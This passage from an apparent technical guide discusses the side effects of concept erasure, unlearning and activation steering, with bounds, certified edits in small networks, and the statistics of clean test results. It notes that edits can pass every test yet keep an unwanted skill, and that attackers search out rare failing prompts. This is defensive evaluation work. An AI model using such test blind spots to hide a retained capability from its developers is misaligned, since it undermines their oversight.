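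The team then compared thirteen methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4, an older image model, with dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as targets. An automatic classifier labelled the images. The table shows five of the methods. All figures are percentages averaged over the targets, and the last column is relative to the original model.

| Method | Direct prompts that no longer produce the target | Indirect prompts that still produce it | Neighbours still drawn correctly |
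|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

No method averaged above 90 per cent in the first column and above 80 per cent in the last. TRUST, which its designers built to preserve other concepts, came fairly close with 94.2 and 76.4. A few combinations passed both thresholds on single targets, but only for castles and for snakes (a target from a follow-up test). These two had the lowest estimated overlap of the ten concepts tested.

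This is decent evidence that entangled concepts are harder to erase cleanly, but the failure of thirteen methods doesn't prove that a better one is impossible.

A closer test of the formula is less convincing than it looks. With STEREO, the movement of neighbours was almost exactly proportional to κ across the five targets, but the team measured the movement at one layer and estimated κ at another. If we use their estimates of κ from the layer where they measured the movement, the proportionality disappears and the rank correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.6. For example, κ at that layer is 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats, although cats' neighbours moved three times as far as castles' did.

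The team also estimated L at about 0.174 from the steepest change among the prompt pairs they tried. An untested pair may show a steeper change, which would make L larger and the minimum lower.

### Minimum damage in language models

To apply this result to a language model, researchers would need a reliable test of whether an answer reveals the forbidden knowledge, which is harder than recognising a horse. They would have to choose token positions as well as a layer, because the activations change with every word the model writes. They would also need to find a value of L that holds for both the original and the edited model, and to measure how many harmless prompts fall in the forbidden region. Even then, γ would only measure how far the activations move, which they can do without changing an answer. The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues showed that entanglement increases damage in small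 language models, but it didn't establish a minimum amount of damage.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, did derive one for steering. They assume that on questions unrelated to the steered behaviour, steering adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest answers. If P₀ is the original probability of a correct answer and a is the steering strength, then with high probability

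P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) m (1 + k²a²/2))

where m and k depend on the model and the question. For small a, the ceiling falls with the square of the strength, while the guaranteed gain in the target behaviour grows roughly in proportion to it. Gentle steering should therefore achieve more for the damage it does than strong steering.

With P₀ = 0.8, m = 0.45 and k = 0.5, which fit the ranges in the paper, the ceiling is 0.90 without steering, 0.83 at a strength of 2.5 and 0.68 at a strength of 5. A ceiling of 0.83 doesn't prove any damage to a model that started at 0.8, although a strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the steered behaviour in the team's tests on Llama 2 13B. At a strength of 5, the formula guarantees a loss of at least 12 percentage points.

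Wolf and colleagues found curves of the predicted shape, but they fitted k to the measurements. The assumption of random noise is also least likely to hold for the side effects that matter most here. If the steered behaviour and another task use the same representation, steering affects the other task in a consistent direction.

Some losses are unavoidable because the property being erased is related to one the developer wants to keep. If gender and profession are related in the data, a representation cannot reveal a person's profession without containing some information about their gender, because anyone who could read the profession could use it to guess the gender better than chance. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a simulation in which properties unrelated to the erased concept stayed almost perfectly readable, while a related property became harder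 to read as the relation grew stronger. The argument applies to any model, but only when the developer wants to remove *all* information about the concept.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a limit on how many factual edits a model can take before they start to disturb other facts. The limit grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so a model four times as wide could take only twice as many edits. The derivation assumes that stored facts lie in nearly perpendicular directions. The limit is based on the expected disturbance, so a particular series of edits may start to disturb other facts before or after reaching it. The paper offers the limit as a design guideline.

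### Damage that cannot exceed a limit

A developer would usually rather know the *most* damage an edit can do. Suppose the edit changes one layer's output by at most e, and the later layers can stretch the difference between two inputs by factors of at most L₁, L₂ and so on. The change at the end of the model is then at most

e × L₁ × L₂ × …

Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proved a general version of this for changes in several layers and checked the proof by computer. But the factors he calculated for five layers of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, were large, between 160,000 and 600,000. In one experiment, he scaled the output of the MLP in layer 15 down to about a third, which leaves six later layers. If each of those had a factor of only 100,000, the bound would allow the change to grow 10³⁰-fold. On the 24 prompts he tested, it grew about 10-fold.

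The bound is so loose because it assumes every layer stretches the change as much as it can. Suppose one layer doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, but each can double the size of a change on its own, so the bound allows a fourfold increase.

Models can be trained to have small factors, but so far this has made them much worse. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a 145-million-parameter model with an overall factor below 10. It predicted 21 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4 per cent for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required raising the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

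Normalisation gives a different kind of limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used it to prove that the later layers add only a bounded amount to each entry of a steered stream, however strong the steering is. This avoids multiplying factors, but the bound doesn't shrink as the steering gets weaker, so it can't be used to prove that weak steering is harmless.

### Bounds for small changes

For a small push, the Jacobian gives a much tighter estimate than the worst case, and a second term can cover the error from treating the model as linear. An appendix to *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025), a paper on shortening models' written reasoning, derives such a bound. Let a be the steering strength and v a steering vector of length 1. Let g be the length of J v, where J is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the scores of the next token. The curvature c limits how fast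 J changes along the path. Then

KL divergence ≤ ¼ (a g + ½ c a²)²

For a push of strength a, the first-order effect is a g, and curvature can add at most ½ c a². Suppose g = 2, c = 1 and the developer wants to keep the divergence below 0.1, the limit Siu and colleagues used when choosing steering settings. The strongest permitted push is 0.05 without the curvature term and about 0.049 with it. At a strength of 4, the two terms are equal, so the linear estimate could be as little as half the actual effect.

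The weak point is c, because the paper assumes that such a number exists. The largest value found on sample texts would not prove that every text stays below it. The bound also covers only the next token. Divergences add up over a long answer, so a limit of 0.01 per token allows a total of 5 over 500 tokens.

Measuring curvature can still help with choosing a vector. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, removed the part of each steering vector along which the model's response curved most sharply. This shortened the vectors by less than 3 per cent in typical settings and hardly changed their direction, but it cut the curvature along them by a median factor of four. They measured the curvature of a score for the target behaviour, so it can't directly replace c.

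Bounds on weight edits also limit changes in activations without guaranteeing behaviour. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) selects weights whose inputs are much more active on the target prompts than on reference prompts. With its setting of 0.37, the bound on the change to a layer's output is at most 0.37 times as large for the reference prompts as for the target prompts. Because this ratio compares two upper bounds, the actual changes could have a different ratio. The result also holds only if the layer's inputs stay fixed, and the paper doesn't present it as a guarantee about the edited model's behaviour.

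### Exact proofs for very small networks

Researchers can prove how an edit changes behaviour if the network is small enough. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, used software that either proves a statement for every input in a region or, for the simplest networks, finds an input for which it is false. They proved that particular edits removed one skill and preserved another for every input in such regions.

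The largest example was a transformer with two layers and 64 numbers per token. The proof that the skill was gone covers changes of up to 0.0091 in each number of the input vectors, and an attack first brought the skill back at 0.03. Replacing a single token with another moves the input about 324 times as far as the proof covers. Each skill also had an exact definition, such as recognising whether one symbol appears more often than another, but there is no such definition for "helping someone build a weapon".

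In these small networks, ablating a circuit that the preserved skill didn't use caused no side effects, while ordinary steering weakened the preserved skill, and did so more at higher strengths. In one transformer, no steering strength removed the unwanted skill while preserving the other.

The team also proved that no fixed testing procedure with finitely many tests can certify that a skill is gone everywhere if the tester sees only inputs and outputs. For any set of test inputs, one can construct a network that gives the same results as one without the skill, but still has the skill in a narrow range between two of those inputs. This can also happen in networks that nobody designed to pass the tests. In 160 networks with ordinary training, three edits passed every test on a full grid and on 1,000 random inputs, but the software then found inputs on which the skill survived.

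### What a clean test result allows

Random tests can put an upper limit on how often a changed model fails, but they can't prove that it never does. If the model fails on a share p of prompts, the probability of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So after 300 tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 per cent. One failure would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent, and two to about 2.1 per cent.

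Uddin and colleagues used the same calculation to estimate how much of the skill had survived in their three misleading edits. None of 2 million random inputs revealed the skill, which gives a limit of 1.5 in a million. That limit is compatible with the software having found inputs on which the skill survived.

A developer who tests 20 behaviours sets 20 limits, any of which could be wrong. To be 95 per cent confident in all the limits together, the developer can allow each one a 0.25 per cent chance of error instead of 5 per cent. Each limit is then about 6/n, so 300 clean tests per behaviour give a limit of 2 per cent. Getting the limit back to 1 per cent takes about 600 clean tests per behaviour, or 12,000 in all.

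The tests also have to be independent. If 300 prompts are really 30 situations with ten wordings each, and the wordings of a situation pass or fail together, the limit is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Prompts that the developer has used to adjust the intervention don't count. Tests picked from the top of a forecast's ranking, such as the one in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, don't count either, because they aren't a random sample.

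Above all, the limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Suppose the changed model fails on every question about medicine doses, and these make up 0.5 per cent of the test distribution. A developer who tests 300 prompts has about a 22 per cent chance of seeing no failures. If a hospital then adopts the model and a fifth of its questions are about doses, the model will fail on a fifth of the hospital's questions. Attackers are a still worse case, because they search for failing prompts and need only one, however rare such prompts are.

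Whether a failure rate is acceptable also depends on the scale of use. At a million requests a day, a 1 per cent failure rate produces 10,000 failures. To show that a disastrous failure happens less than once in a million requests, the developer would need about 3 million tests without one, so it is better to add other safeguards against such failures than to rely on the test result.

### Deciding whether to accept the change

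Before seeing any results, the developer should set a minimum for the required consequences and a maximum for off-target effects, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a loss that has already occurred. How strict these limits should be depends on the purpose of the edit. Losing some virology knowledge may be acceptable if the edit removes help with biological weapons, but the same loss would not be acceptable if the edit were meant to make the model flatter its users less.

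Here is how this might look for the vector that reduces flattery, with invented numbers.

| Measure | Limit set beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery on new prompts | Falls by at least 20 points | Falls by 27, with a 95 per cent range of 23 to 31 |
| Five serious failures, such as helping with a dangerous request that the original model refused | Each below 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence in all five | None in 500 tests each, so each below 0.92 per cent |
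| Mathematics score | Falls by at most 2 points | Falls by 0.6, with a range of 0.1 to 1.1 |
| Warmth towards grieving users, on a four-point scale | Falls by at most 0.3 | Falls by 0.5, with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 |

The vector fails because of the last row. The limits apply to the unfavourable end of each range, so a small test with a wide range can't pass by luck. If one type of serious failure had occurred once in its 500 tests, the upper end of its range would have been about 1.3 per cent, and the vector would have failed there too. The developer can change the vector and test it again on new prompts, but may not keep adding tests until the result looks better.

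Before accepting a side effect, the developer should try at least one other method. A high estimated overlap is a reason to expect some loss, but none of the minimums above shows that a particular loss in a large language model is unavoidable. The developer should also consider leaving the model as it is, especially if adding a sentence to the prompt would be enough.

Acceptance applies only to the exact model that passed the tests. Andric records the edit, the test results and a digital fingerprint of the test data so that someone else can repeat the check. With a fingerprint of the model's weights as well, they could also check whether the deployed model is the one that passed.

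After any later edit, fine-tuning or compression, the developer has to test the whole model again, including the earlier edits. Suppose the correct answer scores 1 point above the runner-up, and two edits each reduce that lead by 0.6. The correct answer still wins after either edit alone, but loses after both. *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) makes this point about models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory, and gives a way to certify whole groups of weight changes at once. Without such a certificate, the developer has to test the edits in combination.

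The developer also needs a way to undo the change, and should decide in advance what would trigger undoing it, such as a given number of confirmed failures in a week. Steering is the easiest to undo, because the operator can switch it off. For a weight edit, the developer should keep a full copy of the earlier weights. Subtracting the edit isn't enough if other edits followed it, because the later edits were calculated with it in place and nobody has tested them without it.

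After unlearning, the saved copy of the original weights still contains the dangerous knowledge, so it needs as much protection as the original model did. Restoring those weights also can't undo what users have already done based on the edited model's answers. A developer who is unsure about a change can therefore release it to a small share of users first.
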